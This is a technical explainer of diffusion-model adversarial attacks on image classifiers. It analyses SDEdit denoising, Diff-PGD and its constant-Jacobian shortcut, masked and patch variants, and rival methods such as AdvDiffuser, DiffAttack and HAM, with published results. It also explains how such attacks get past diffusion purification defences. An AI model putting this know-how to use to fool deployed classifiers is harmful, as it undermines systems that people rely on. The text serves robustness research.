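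The formula uses the density of noisy images, which becomes smoother as more noise is added. With light noise, the density has separate peaks near different kinds of picture, but heavy noise merges them into one broad hump. The uphill direction then points towards the average of all the images, as it did for the pixel at step 500.

The reverse process also does not maximize probability density, which is useful because the images with the highest density tend to be blurry or cartoon-like. In its standard version, the small steps and fresh noise lead to a typical image with a normal amount of texture.

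### How much noise covers a 16/255 perturbation

Meng and colleagues used a linear noise schedule that raises β from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps. Diffusion models usually store pixel values on a scale from −1 to 1, twice as wide as the 0-to-1 scale, so a change of 16/255 becomes about 0.125. The table follows from these numbers. Its fifth column compares the perturbation with the noise after the first step of SDEdit.

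| Step K | ᾱ | Weight of the image | Standard deviation of the noise | 16/255 change ÷ noise | Where this depth occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.61 | Main experiments of Xue and colleagues |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.37 | Shallow end of their recommended range |
| 300 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.10 | Deep end of that range, shallow end for stroke paintings |
| 500 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.04 | Usual depth for stroke paintings in Meng and colleagues |

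At step 60, the noise has a standard deviation of about 26 brightness levels relative to the picture, compared with 16 for the perturbation. Suppose an attack raises half the pixels by 16 levels and leaves the rest unchanged. Someone who knows a pixel's original value and sees its noisy value can tell whether it was raised at most about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The picture is still visible through the noise because its features cover many pixels. Averaging over a patch of 10 by 10 pixels reduces the noise from 26 levels to 2.6, so the patch's brightness is still clear. At step 500, the noise amounts to about 437 levels, more than the difference between black and white. Only the layout and the large areas of colour remain, and the model has to generate the rest. That works for a stroke painting, but not for an attack that needs to preserve a particular photograph.

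At step 60, the noise hides the perturbation in each individual pixel and keeps the picture, but the perturbation as a whole is still detectable. Suppose all 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 image move by 16 levels. An observer who knows the exact pattern can add up the evidence from every pixel, and the pattern then stands out from the noise by 0.61 × √150,528, or about 237 standard deviations. This figure does not fall to one standard deviation until around step 875, where the picture's weight is about 0.02, so no depth hides the whole perturbation while keeping the picture.

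The added noise alone therefore does not erase the perturbation. The denoiser has to remove it, which it can do because PGD's grain resembles Gaussian noise more than anything in the training photographs. A perturbation of the same size that looked like fur or the edge of a shadow could survive denoising, and the attack built on SDEdit searches for perturbations that survive.

### When denoising resembles a projection

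Meng and colleagues describe SDEdit as gradually projecting a stroke painting onto the manifold of natural images. In geometry, a projection maps a point to the nearest point in a set. It gives the same result every time and doesn't move points that are already in the set.

Denoising comes close to this when there is little noise and the input is already near the surface. Take data that follow a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, with variance λ along some direction. A perfect denoiser multiplies the input's component in that direction, on average over the added noise, by

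ᾱλ / (ᾱλ + 1 − ᾱ)

At step 60, the denoiser keeps 99.8% of the input's component along a direction in which photographs vary with a standard deviation of 5, and 0.2% along one with a standard deviation of 0.01. It therefore barely changes the input along the surface and removes nearly everything perpendicular to it. In the 101-coordinate example, this amounts to resetting the unused coordinates to zero.

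The resemblance weakens as K grows. Under heavy noise, the average covers images that are far apart, so one denoising step gives a blur. The remaining steps sharpen the blur into one of the possible images, and the noise determines which one. In the single-pixel example, a random reverse process that starts from xₜ = 0.17 at step 500 ends at 0.5 about 51% of the time and at −0.5 the rest of the time, although the input was 0.6. Meng and colleagues count this variety as an advantage, since a user can choose among several bedrooms. For an adversarial example it is a risk, because the correct label must stay the same. If an edit with a large K turns a terrier into a spaniel, a classifier that labels the image "spaniel" is correct.

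Running SDEdit again on its own output changes the image further. Meng and colleagues found that running the whole cycle up to three times worked reasonably well and that more repeats gave more realistic images. This improvement implies that the first pass had not put the image on the manifold.

They also give a limit on how far the output can move. In the version of the process that leaves the image at full weight and adds noise with standard deviation σ, the squared distance is, with high probability, at most about

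σ² · (Cσ² + d)

where d is the number of pixel values and C is an upper limit on the squared length of the estimated gradient of log density. This is a loose limit. With the noise of step 60, the term in d alone permits a typical change of 26 levels per value, more than the whole 16/255 budget. The printed proof also measures the distance from the noisy version of the input, not from the input itself. The result explains why a small K keeps the change small, but it does not guarantee that the content survives.

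### Natural according to which model

The objection that most often applies to SDEdit is that a diffusion model's only information about photographs comes from its training set, so "natural" means "typical for that model". Meng and colleagues used separate models for bedrooms, churches, cats, horses and faces, and what counts as natural differs among them. They note that even the realistic samples closest to an all-white input can be quite far from it, so only a deep edit will give a realistic result, although a photograph of thick fog may be almost white.

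The SDEdit paper also tests a model trained on churches with a painting of a horse. It reports that SDEdit was generally tolerant of such inputs, but supports this only with example pictures and doesn't measure how much of the horse remained. The model's conditional average is taken only over churches, so adding more noise before denoising should pull the picture further towards a church.

The objection probably matters less for shallow edits. At step 60 the scene is still legible, and the denoiser mainly has to restore edges and surfaces, which look similar in pictures of churches and horses. Xue and colleagues also used a diffusion model trained on ImageNet to attack ImageNet classifiers, so the two training distributions match closely. The same model would be a poor test of whether an X-ray image looks natural. Even in ordinary photographs, SDEdit may remove sensor noise that people accept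 as natural, making the image more typical under the model but less like what the camera recorded.

Meng and colleagues tested SDEdit's images with a detector designed for images from generative adversarial networks (GANs). It caught up to 93% of GAN images but fewer than 3% of SDEdit's bedroom images. The detector had learned the traces of a different kind of generator, so this result doesn't prove that SDEdit leaves no traces.

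### Adding a gradient during denoising

So far the image has moved only towards what the diffusion model makes likely. Many methods add a second gradient at each reverse step to steer the image towards a class y. Bayes' rule gives the ideal form:

∇log pₜ(xₜ | y) = ∇log pₜ(xₜ) + ∇log pₜ(y | xₜ)

The last term comes from a classifier that gives the probability of class y for an image at noise level t. A sampler that followed this sum exactly would produce ordinary images of class y, so guidance does not inherently push images off the manifold. Meng and colleagues used this form of guidance in a version of SDEdit that takes a class label as well as a painting.

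Training-free guidance, the subject of Lee and Lee's paper, replaces the last term with one that is easier to compute. It applies an ordinary classifier to x̂₀, the current estimate of the clean image, and multiplies the gradient by a strength ρ. The sum is then no longer the gradient of the correct density, and errors in x̂₀ carry over into the guidance.

Two of Lee and Lee's results show when this does most harm. For networks that predict noise, the factor that magnifies errors in x̂₀ is √(1 − ᾱₜ) / √ᾱₜ. With the linear schedule, it is about 0.2 at step 60, 3.4 at step 500 and 157 at step 1,000. The factor that governs the pull back towards the data, 1 / (1 − ᾱₜ), falls from about 25 at step 60 to 1.1 at step 500. Sampling from pure noise therefore begins at the steps where the steering is worst and the diffusion model does least to correct it.

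The toy experiment with crossing lines fits this account, but the bird-species tests are less clear-cut when the guidance strength varies. For PixelFlow, which predicts the difference between the clean image and the noise, the Fréchet inception distance from real bird photographs (lower means more realistic) fell from 44.1 without guidance to 36.2 at moderate strength, then rose to 47.7 at the highest. The share of images that a separate classifier assigned to the intended species fell from 20.5% at the weakest guidance to 18.1% at the strongest.

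DiT predicts noise and should have done worst, but it showed no such reversal. Its distance from real birds fell from 42.8 to 36.7 and was still falling at the highest strength tested. However, its images repeated a few poses and dark backgrounds, which suggests damage. Their distance from ImageNet as a whole also rose from 5.5 to 14.2, which could be another sign of damage, but a successful move from general bird classes to particular species raises this distance too. JiT-H, which predicts the clean image, did best, but its distance from real birds also rose slightly at the end, from 30.6 to 31.4. Each setting was run only once, so small differences like this one may be chance.

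Lee and Lee give a plainer example of guidance going too far. They steered images towards the style of a painting and checked whether a classifier still recognised the original subject. For DiT, the images kept matching the style more closely as the guidance strength increased, but the share of recognisable subjects fell from 89% to 1.5%. The steering objective can keep improving after an image has lost its content, so a good score on it is not evidence that the image is still natural.

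Lee and Lee's image-generation tests all started from pure noise, while an edit that begins at step 60 avoids the range where their analysis predicts the most trouble. The attack built on SDEdit also differs in using its gradient to change the image that enters SDEdit, leaving the denoising steps unchanged.

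## Diff-PGD: projected gradient descent through a diffusion denoiser

Diff-PGD is PGD with SDEdit inserted between the image and the classifier. The attacker still changes pixel values within an ℓ∞ bound, but at each step the classifier receives a denoised copy of the image. A change therefore helps the attack only if it survives denoising. Xue and colleagues believed Diff-PGD was the first method to use a diffusion model to make adversarial examples.

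### One round of the attack

Let xⁱ be the image after i rounds and x₀ⁱ its denoised copy. One round of Diff-PGD is

x₀ⁱ = SDEdit(xⁱ, K)

xⁱ⁺¹ = Π( xⁱ + η · sign(∇L(x₀ⁱ, y)) )

The gradient is with respect to xⁱ, the image that goes into SDEdit, although the loss depends on the image that comes out.

With K = 3, the attacker starts each round by adding noise to xⁱ and running the denoiser three times. The classifier then labels the result, and the attacker computes the loss for the correct label. The attacker backpropagates this loss through the classifier and the three denoiser passes to get the gradient at the pixels of xⁱ. The signed step and projection that follow are the same as in ordinary PGD.

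SDEdit draws new noise in every round, so a change that works with only one draw brings little lasting gain. After n rounds, SDEdit runs once more on xⁿ to produce x₀ⁿ. Ten rounds with K = 3 take 33 forward and 30 backward passes through the denoiser, which ordinary PGD does not use.

The attacker needs white-box access to the classifier but can choose any diffusion model. The ImageNet diffusion model that Xue and colleagues used takes no class label, so the classifier's gradient is the only part of the attack designed to push the image away from its correct label.

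### How the denoiser changes the gradient

By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to xⁱ is Jᵀg. Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the denoised pixels, and J is the Jacobian of SDEdit, the matrix of rates at which each denoised value changes with each input value. Ordinary PGD has no denoiser, so J is the identity matrix and the gradient is g.

For a perfect denoiser that works in a single step, J has a simple form. The probability of a clean image x₀ given its noisy version xₜ is proportional to

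p(x₀) · exp( −‖xₜ − √ᾱₜ · x₀‖² / (2(1 − ᾱₜ)) )

The denoiser returns the average of x₀ under this distribution. Differentiating that average with respect to xₜ, and allowing for the factor √ᾱₜ by which the forward process shrinks the input, gives

J = ᾱₜ / (1 − ᾱₜ) · Cov(x₀ | xₜ)

The last term is the covariance matrix of the clean images that could have produced xₜ. It is large along directions in which those images differ and close to zero along directions in which they agree. For example, if the plausible clean versions of a patch of sky are all smooth but differ in brightness, J removes the pixel-scale grain from the gradient and keeps the component that changes the brightness of the whole patch.

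The effect is large because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient at each pixel. Suppose the gradient g in one patch is 1 at every pixel plus random grain with a standard deviation of 10. If the attacker takes the sign of g directly, about 54% of the pixels move up and 46% move down. With a budget of 16 levels, the patch becomes only 1.3 levels brighter on average. If J first shrinks the grain to 0.2% of its size, as in the earlier Gaussian example, every pixel moves up and the patch becomes 16 levels brighter. This fits the smoother perturbation maps that Xue and colleagues show for Diff-PGD.

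### Denoising a finished PGD image

Applying SDEdit only after PGD has finished often restores the correct label, because PGD computes its loss on the grainy image. Once the grain has fooled the classifier, the remaining rounds raise a loss that is already high, and nothing directs them towards changes that would survive denoising. SDEdit then removes most of the grain. When Xue and colleagues denoised finished PGD images, the success rate against ResNet-50, a standard convolutional classifier, was only 35%.

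In Diff-PGD, grain that the denoiser removes does not raise the loss. The denoised image is still classified correctly, so the loss gradient still points toward changes that could alter the label.

### Two outputs and one budget

Diff-PGD returns two images. The first, xⁿ, is the image the attacker has been adjusting, before denoising. Projection keeps all its values within ε of the original. The second, x₀ⁿ, is the denoised version of xⁿ. It looks less noisy and more natural, but it may exceed the ε budget because no projection follows the last run of SDEdit.

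Its difference from the original x has two parts:

x₀ⁿ − x = [SDEdit(x, K) − x] + [SDEdit(xⁿ, K) − SDEdit(x, K)]

The first bracket is the change SDEdit would make to the untouched photograph, and the second is the change the attack adds. Both runs must use the same noise to separate the two cleanly. If the denoiser smooths a bright speck into its surroundings, the speck can change by 50 levels without contributing to the attack.

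In *AdvAD*, Li, He and colleagues (2025) measured how much Diff-PGD changes images, using its official code and default settings on 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs. Against ResNet-50, the largest change to any pixel value was 0.246, or about 63/255. This is almost four times the 16/255 budget of the original experiments, so they almost certainly measured the denoised images.

Most pixels changed much less. The ℓ2 norm of 11.43 corresponds to a root-mean-square change of 7.5 levels, compared with 5.4 for the PGD images in the same test, which had a budget of 8/255. One would expect a denoiser that redraws fine detail to make large changes to a few pixels.

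A comparison with PGD at equal ε should use xⁿ, because it is the only output that obeys the bound. It should also give xⁿ to the classifier directly. This test puts Diff-PGD at a disadvantage, because its loss doesn't depend on the classifier's output for xⁿ without denoising.

A comparison of natural appearance should use x₀ⁿ, but ε limits only the search, not the distance between x₀ⁿ and the original. A fair comparison therefore needs a PGD image at the same measured distance from the original. Running SDEdit on an unattacked photograph would also show how much of the effect comes from denoising alone. Xue and colleagues compared x₀ⁿ with PGD images at a nominal 16/255, both in their example pictures and in their survey of 87 people. This fairly tests which method produces more realistic pictures, but it does not compare the two attacks under the same norm bound.

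### Settings and success rates in 2023

Xue and colleagues mainly attacked ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs, using ten iterations. They varied the denoising schedule between experiments, so the same K can correspond to very different depths. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the linear noise schedule described earlier.

| Experiment | ε | Step size η | DDIM steps | K | Approximate step of 1,000 | Noise, in brightness levels |
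|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main attack on whole images | 16/255 | 2/255 | 50 | 3 | 60 | 26 |
| Attack on a masked region | 16/255 | 2/255 | 50 | 2 | 40 | 18 |
| Smaller budget | 8/255 | not stated | 50 or 100 | 2 | 40 or 20 | 18 or 10 |
| Larger budget | 32/255 | 4/255 | 10 | 2 | 200 | 92 |
| Restyled regions and printed patches | – | – | 10 | 2 | 200 | 92 |

The researchers paired the larger budget with a much deeper edit. They say the images at 32/255 look realistic, but these images do not show that the shallow edit used in the main experiments could hide a perturbation of that size.

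In the main test, the researchers attacked 250 images from the ImageNet validation set and plotted the success rate against the number of rounds. Diff-PGD reached a high rate after more than five rounds. Five steps of 2/255 can change a value by at most 10 levels, so much of the success came before any pixel reached its perturbation limit. The start of the curve is hard to interpret because ResNet-50 mislabels some ordinary photographs and SDEdit can cause further errors without any attack.

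The method also worked on two vision transformers. With ten rounds, it fooled ViT-base on every image and BEiT-large on 99.6% of them, at both 8/255 and 16/255.

Xue and colleagues also report 100% success for an ℓ2 version with a budget of 16/255, but this budget is difficult to interpret. If it limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, it is about 1/390 of the length of a perturbation that changes every value by 16/255. They may have scaled the norm differently, for example by averaging over pixels.

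### Treating the Jacobian as a constant

Most of the extra cost of Diff-PGD comes from backpropagation through the denoiser. Xue and colleagues also tested a cheaper version, called v2, that replaces the Jacobian with a constant c:

∇ₓL ≈ c · ∇ₓ₀L

The attacker still runs SDEdit in full, but computes the gradient only as far back as the denoised image x₀ⁱ and applies it to xⁱ. Any positive c gives the same update, because the update uses only the sign of each gradient component.

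On one RTX A6000 graphics card, with K = 3 and ten rounds, the shortcut reduced the time per image from about 10 seconds to 5 and memory from about 20 GB to 4 GB. With K = 2, time fell from 8 seconds to 4 and memory from 18 GB to 4 GB. The success rate against ResNet-50 was 99.6% at 16/255 and 98.8% at 8/255, or one failure and three failures if these tests used the same 250 images. With fifteen rounds, the success rate reached 100% at both budgets.

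The approximation looks too crude to work, since a denoiser that removes grain and keeps shading is clearly not the same as multiplication by a constant. One reason it works is that a covariance matrix can't reverse a direction completely. For the ideal one-step denoiser, a small step of size η along g changes the loss on the denoised image by about

η · gᵀJg ≥ 0

so it does not lower the loss, to first order. Taking signs and chaining several denoising steps both weaken this guarantee, but the uncorrected gradient should still point roughly uphill.

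An ℓ∞ budget also lets the shortcut move coordinates that have no effect without shortening the step in those that do. In the 101-coordinate example, the ideal denoiser resets the hundred unused coordinates to zero, so the true gradient moves only u. The shortcut moves all 101 coordinates by η, and the denoiser discards the changes to the unused hundred, but u still moves by the full η. Under an ℓ2 budget, the coordinates would share the step length, and u would move by only 71% of it.

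The shortcut works less well on real images, because grain and shading share the same pixels. In the patch example, it brightens the patch by 1.3 levels instead of 16. If the grain in the gradient were only as strong as the even component, the patch would brighten by about 11 levels. The shortcut therefore loses more strength when the gradient is grainier.

An undefended ResNet-50 is easy enough to fool that an attack can succeed despite such losses. Li and colleagues fooled it on 98.6% of images with ordinary PGD at only 8/255, so a success rate near 100% is a weak test of how good the approximation is.

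Denoising a finished PGD image is a more informative comparison. Both that procedure and the shortcut use the sign of a gradient that hasn't passed through the denoiser, but PGD computes it on the grainy image and the shortcut computes it on the denoised one. PGD had a success rate of 35% after denoising, while the shortcut had 99.6%. Part of this gap may be due to the deeper denoising in the PGD test, at about step 100. Even so, computing the loss on the denoised image seems to matter more than having the exact gradient through the denoiser.

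### When the shortcut is too weak

Researchers who attack purification defences were already using the same idea before Diff-PGD, under the name backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). They run the defence as it is, but replace it with something simpler when computing gradients. The replacement is often the identity, which has the same effect as a constant. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that this works well against blurring filters and JPEG compression but much less well against diffusion purifiers. It attributes the difference to the filters leaving a clean image almost unchanged, while a diffusion purifier alters one considerably. By that account, the shortcut should work best for Diff-PGD when K is small.

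*Keep It Real* (2025) reports that a BPDA attack with a budget of 8/255, which used a U-Net for the gradients, did no better than random noise against a diffusion purifier. An attack that computed gradients through the entire defence reduced accuracy over 100 rounds, but took two days on two A100 graphics cards.

Computing the full gradient does not have to use much memory. Gradient checkpointing stores only a few intermediate results and recomputes the others, which takes longer. *ADBM* (2024) used it to attack DiffPure, a standard diffusion purifier. The attack ran for 200 rounds and averaged the gradient over 20 noise draws in each. The defended classifier's accuracy fell to 45.83%, compared with 71.29% in DiffPure's original evaluation and 51.13% in a later, stronger one. The attack uses 4,000 noise draws per image, while ten rounds of Diff-PGD use ten.

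These results matter when researchers use the shortcut to test defences. *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024) calls v2 a state-of-the-art attack on diffusion purification and uses it to evaluate a new purifier. The purifier raised accuracy under attack from 16.6% with DiffPure to 34.1% on one vision transformer, and it reached 53.9% on another, Swin-B. An attack with the full gradient might lower all of these figures. The shortcut can therefore show that a purifier is vulnerable, but its failure is only weak evidence that the purifier is secure.

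*Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares the two gradients in another attack, run once with a constant in place of the Jacobian and once with the full gradient. Success against the ResNet-50 used to make the images was almost the same (99.6% and 99.7%), but average success against other classifiers was 75.3% with the constant and 88.0% with the full gradient. The two versions also used different numbers of diffusion steps (50 and 10), so the gradient may not account for the whole difference. Still, the result suggests that attacking a known, undefended classifier is too easy a test to show what the approximation loses.

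### Attacking only part of an image

Diff-rPGD, the masked version, confines the attack to a chosen region. Let M be a mask that is 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere, and let ∘ denote multiplication pixel by pixel. After each denoising step k, the method protects the pixels outside the region with the replacement step from SDEdit:

xₖ ← M ∘ xₖ + (1 − M) ∘ x̃ₖ

Here x̃ₖ is the current image with the noise of step k added. The classifier then receives the original photograph with the denoised region inserted. The PGD step changes pixels only where M is 1, so pixels outside the region keep their original values. If M is 1 everywhere, the method reduces to Diff-PGD.

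The replacement step helps because the denoiser's output at each pixel depends on the pixels around it. With the true surroundings in place at every step, the denoiser can continue edges and lighting across the border of the region. Denoising the region separately and pasting it back into the photograph would be more likely to leave a seam.

Xue and colleagues compared Diff-rPGD with masked PGD on the same randomly placed squares, each 40% of the image's height and width, or 16% of its area. In their examples, the region attacked with Diff-rPGD blends into the photograph better. This evidence is visual, so it is weaker than the success rates for whole images.

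Diff-PGD has two further variants. In the first, the attacker gives a region a chosen style, such as a new colour for a car, and then runs Diff-PGD to make the result adversarial. This avoids having to balance the style against the attack in a single loss. The second variant produces patches to print and attach to real objects, and it has no pixel budget. The printed patches fooled a classifier in photographs of a computer mouse and a backpack taken from several camera positions, but two objects are too few to estimate a general success rate.

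### Diff-PGD as a baseline in later papers

Later researchers have mostly used Diff-PGD as a baseline to improve on. Li and colleagues compared it with PGD on four classifiers. In the table, a lower Fréchet inception distance is better.

| Classifier | Success, PGD | Success, Diff-PGD | Largest change, PGD | Largest change, Diff-PGD | Fréchet distance, PGD | Fréchet distance, Diff-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
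| ResNet-50 | 98.6% | 92.1% | 8 levels | 63 levels | 35.3 | 22.2 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 99.9% | 76.9% | 8 levels | 62 levels | 32.0 | 21.1 |
| Swin-Base | 98.5% | 69.1% | 8 levels | 62 levels | 21.3 | 16.2 |
| VisionMamba-Small | 95.7% | 83.4% | 8 levels | 63 levels | 26.1 | 21.0 |

Diff-PGD had a better Fréchet distance and a lower success rate on every classifier. Because the comparison doesn't match the budgets, it cannot show how much the denoiser lowers the success rate at a given distance. It does show that the near-perfect success rates from 2023 don't automatically carry over to newer classifiers or default settings.

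Several things could explain the lower rates. The final run of SDEdit uses new noise, so an image that fooled the classifier during the attack may no longer fool it after the last denoising. The default settings may also differ from those in the original experiments, and Xue and colleagues do not specify which of the two outputs their reported success rates are for. Li and colleagues attribute the lower success to denoising, which is used to avoid large semantic changes. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

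Diff-PGD was also much slower than PGD. On an RTX 3090 graphics card, attacking ResNet-50 took 6,057 seconds with Diff-PGD and 25 seconds with PGD. Diff-PGD took about 6 seconds per image, in line with the original timings.

Jiang and colleagues added momentum to Diff-PGD, so that each step also depends on the gradients from earlier steps. Their version fooled the four classifiers it was made for on 95.4% to 97.4% of images, but they found the perturbations noticeable. Against ResNet-50, their attacked images had a structural similarity of 0.71 to the originals, where 1 means identical. Li and colleagues measured 0.89 for the standard version against the same classifier. Results for "Diff-PGD" therefore depend heavily on the version and its settings.

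Descriptions of the method vary too. Jiang and colleagues describe it as adding a norm-bounded perturbation and then translating the image with a diffusion model, which leaves out the gradient through the denoiser. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, group it with attacks that perturb the image during denoising, although Diff-PGD changes only the image that enters SDEdit. *DPAC* (2025), which generates adversarial images from scratch, leaves Diff-PGD out of its comparison because Diff-PGD needs a source photograph. *DPAC* also credits Diff-PGD with keeping attacks "on-manifold", but the only test of this is the attacker's own denoiser, and the denoiser's final pass applies only to x₀ⁿ.

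*DeContext as Defense* (2025) uses the name "Diff-PGD" for a different attack, which alters a photograph so that an image-editing model cannot reconstruct its target properly. That attack raises the editing model's own error and involves no classifier, so its results, including its failure against newer transformer-based editors, are not evidence about the method of Xue and colleagues.

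## Other ways to steer a diffusion model towards adversarial images

Before diffusion models became practical, attackers used generative adversarial networks (GANs). *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (Zhao, Dua and Singh, 2018) and *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Shu and colleagues, 2018) both searched a GAN's latent codes for ones that decode to images a classifier would mislabel. *ScoreAdv* (Huang and Tang, 2025) argues that diffusion models suit the task better than GANs because they train more stably and produce better, more varied images. *AdvDiffuser* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) compared its diffusion attack with the GAN attack of Song, Shu and colleagues by using both to generate faces from scratch that would fool the same adversarially trained gender classifier. The diffusion attack succeeded 99.1% of the time with a Fréchet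 inception distance of 8.4, and the GAN attack succeeded 91.1% of the time with a distance of 15.6.

At least three teams believed they were the first to attack with a diffusion model: Xue and colleagues with Diff-PGD, the AdvDiffuser team, and Chen, Chen and colleagues with DiffAttack (*Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack*). Judging by their preprint numbers, Diff-PGD and a fourth method, ACA (*Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack*), both date from May 2023, with ACA slightly earlier. The DiffAttack team lists both as later than its own first release, which would make the order DiffAttack, ACA, Diff-PGD. AdvDiffuser appeared at a conference later that year, but that doesn't establish when the work began.

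The methods differ mainly in where they apply the classifier's gradient. Diff-PGD applies it to the image that goes into SDEdit. AdvDiffuser and ScoreAdv apply it to the partly denoised image, while DiffAttack and ACA apply it to a noisy code recovered from the photograph. HAM, a newer attack, changes that code again at every denoising step, and APA also retrains part of the diffusion model.

### Gradients during denoising: AdvDiffuser and ScoreAdv

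AdvDiffuser starts from pure noise, even when the goal is to imitate a photograph. The diffusion model takes the correct label as an input, so without the attack it would generate an ordinary picture of that class. After each denoising step, the attacker runs a short PGD attack on the partly denoised image, limiting the ℓ2 size of the change to a fixed fraction of the noise at that step. The permitted change therefore shrinks as the picture becomes clearer, and later denoising steps can smooth away visible grain.

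To keep the result close to a photograph, the attacker makes a mask m with Grad-CAM, a technique that uses a classifier's gradients to mark the regions behind its decision. The mask runs from 0 to 1 and is highest on those regions. Each step ends by mixing in the photograph x, with noise added to match the current step:

xₜ₋₁ = m ∘ noised(x) + (1 − m) ∘ PGD(denoised xₜ)

This resembles the replacement step in Diff-rPGD, but the mask has soft edges. Where m is 1, the output matches the photograph exactly. Where m is 0.7, a pixel that the model would have made 100 levels brighter ends up 30 levels brighter. Nothing limits the total change outside the mask, and without a photograph there is no mask.

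AdvDiffuser applies the classifier to images that are still noisy, although it was trained on clean ones. Each PGD run stops as soon as the classifier is wrong. The classifier is usually wrong already when the image is nearly pure noise, so PGD probably changes the image mostly in the later denoising steps.

ScoreAdv also works during denoising, but replaces the PGD run with a single gradient step towards a chosen wrong label:

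x̃ = x̄ + s · σₜ² · ∇log p(wrong label | x̄)

Here x̄ is the image after the ordinary denoising step, σₜ² is the variance of the noise that step adds, and s is a strength, which Huang and Tang set to 0.3. Meanwhile, the diffusion model pulls the image towards the correct label through classifier-free guidance, which predicts the noise with and without the label, then exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. ScoreAdv also builds its mask differently, by covering parts of the photograph and recording how the classifier's score changes. After producing each complete image, it adds noise again and repeats the process, for three cycles in total.

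The two pulls can be read as a search for images that score well on a product:

p(image | correct label) × p(wrong label | image)

The diffusion model supplies the first factor and the classifier supplies the second. Their product is high for a picture of a husky with a misleading texture, but also for a picture of an animal halfway between a husky and a wolf. The product doesn't favour the husky over the hybrid, and ScoreAdv has no norm bound that would rule the hybrid out. When a photograph is available, ScoreAdv relies mainly on the mask to do this.

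For face recognition, Huang and Tang compute the gradient on an estimate of the clean image, because the recognition model learned from clean images. They use the noisy image for classification, even though the classifier also learned from clean images.

### Editing a recovered code: DiffAttack and ACA

DiffAttack starts from a noisy code that already contains the photograph. It uses Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model whose encoder compresses a picture before diffusion begins. The encoder reduces a picture of 224 × 224 pixels to 28 × 28 × 4, or 3,136, values.

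The attacker recovers the noisy code by DDIM inversion. The deterministic DDIM formula can move an image to a noisier step as well as to a cleaner one, so applying it repeatedly turns the picture into a code that denoises back to nearly the same picture. The small error arises because each inversion step estimates the noise from the cleaner image, whereas denoising estimates it from the noisier one. DiffAttack reduces this error by adjusting the model's representation of an empty prompt.

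The attacker then changes the code over 30 rounds to lower a combined loss:

−10 · J + 10,000 · V + 100 · ‖S − S*‖²

J is the classifier's cross-entropy for the correct label. V and S come from attention, the mechanism by which parts of a neural network weigh information from one another. Cross-attention maps show how strongly each word of the prompt is linked to each region of the picture. V is the variance of the map for the object's name, so lowering it spreads the model's attention evenly and makes the object less distinct to Stable Diffusion. S describes how regions relate to one another, and S* describes the same for the original picture, so the last term penalises changes in layout.

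That penalty and the starting code keep the result close to the photograph, but neither the code nor the pixels have a distance limit. In one example from Chen and colleagues, DiffAttack changed at least one pixel value by 214 of 255 levels (0.84 on a 0-to-1 scale), while the pixel-bounded attacks shown beside it stayed within 16 levels.

The depth of the inversion matters more than the layout penalty. The table shows the results of adding one control at a time, for images made to fool Inception-v3, an older convolutional classifier. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares the features a network extracts from the original and altered images, and lower values mean the two are more similar.

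| DiffAttack version | Fréchet distance | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| 10 inversion steps, no other control | 97.9 | 0.372 |
| 5 inversion steps, no other control | 66.7 | 0.142 |
| 5 steps, with layout penalty | 63.5 | 0.131 |
| 5 steps, with layout penalty and corrected inversion | 62.3 | 0.126 |

The final images' Fréchet distance is close to the 57.8 scored by unaltered photographs in the same test. Five inversion steps out of 20 correspond to about step 250 of 1,000, much deeper than the step 60 used in the main Diff-PGD experiments.

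DiffAttack also tests changing the text prompt instead of the code. It replaces the correct class name with the classifier's second choice, then adjusts that name's representation to fool the classifier. Against Inception-v3, this worked about as well as changing the code and altered the pictures slightly less, but other classifiers were right 80.1% of the time on average, compared with 65.4% when changing the code. Naming the wrong class in the prompt also steers the model towards drawing the wrong object.

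ACA, from Zhaoyu Chen, Bo Li and colleagues (2023), also edits a code recovered by DDIM inversion, but usually inverts all the way to the initial noise. It avoids backpropagating through the long denoising path by treating the path's Jacobian as a constant, as Diff-PGD v2 does. Changes to the initial noise can affect the composition as well as the detail, because the whole picture still has to form.

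### Changes at every step: HAM

DiffAttack and ACA change one noisy code and then denoise it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Point Perturbation*, argue that small errors accumulate during denoising and pull the picture away from natural images. Their method, HAM (hierarchical attacks with manifold awareness), intervenes at every step instead.

HAM inverts the photograph for 12 steps out of a 30-step schedule and stores the clean code z* at each of them. On the way back, each step of the attack works as follows:

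1. Denoise the current code z all the way to a picture, classify it, and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to z.
2. Combine this gradient with those from earlier steps and remove its component along the noise that the diffusion model predicts.
3. Move every value of z by a small, fixed amount according to the sign of the result.
4. Reset the mean and standard deviation of each of the code's channels to those of the clean code z*.
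5. Take one ordinary denoising step without a text prompt.

The reset in step 4 has a simple formula, applied to each channel separately:

z ← μ(z*) + σ(z*) · (z − μ(z)) / σ(z)

Resetting each channel's mean and standard deviation prevents overall drift in the values, but doesn't constrain their arrangement. Shuffling the values within a channel could make the picture unrecognisable, yet the reset would not undo the shuffle because the mean and standard deviation would stay the same. The size of each move is limited to 0.035 at the noisiest step and less afterwards, but nothing limits how far the final pixels can be from the photograph.

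Step 2 assumes that the predicted noise points straight out of the natural-image manifold. Even if it does, the step removes only one direction out of 3,136, and a thin surface has many directions that lead out of it. Taking signs in step 3 can also put back some of the component that the projection removed. In two dimensions, suppose the predicted noise is (1, 2) and the remaining gradient is (2, −1), which is perpendicular to it. The signs of that gradient are (1, −1), which is not perpendicular to (1, 2).

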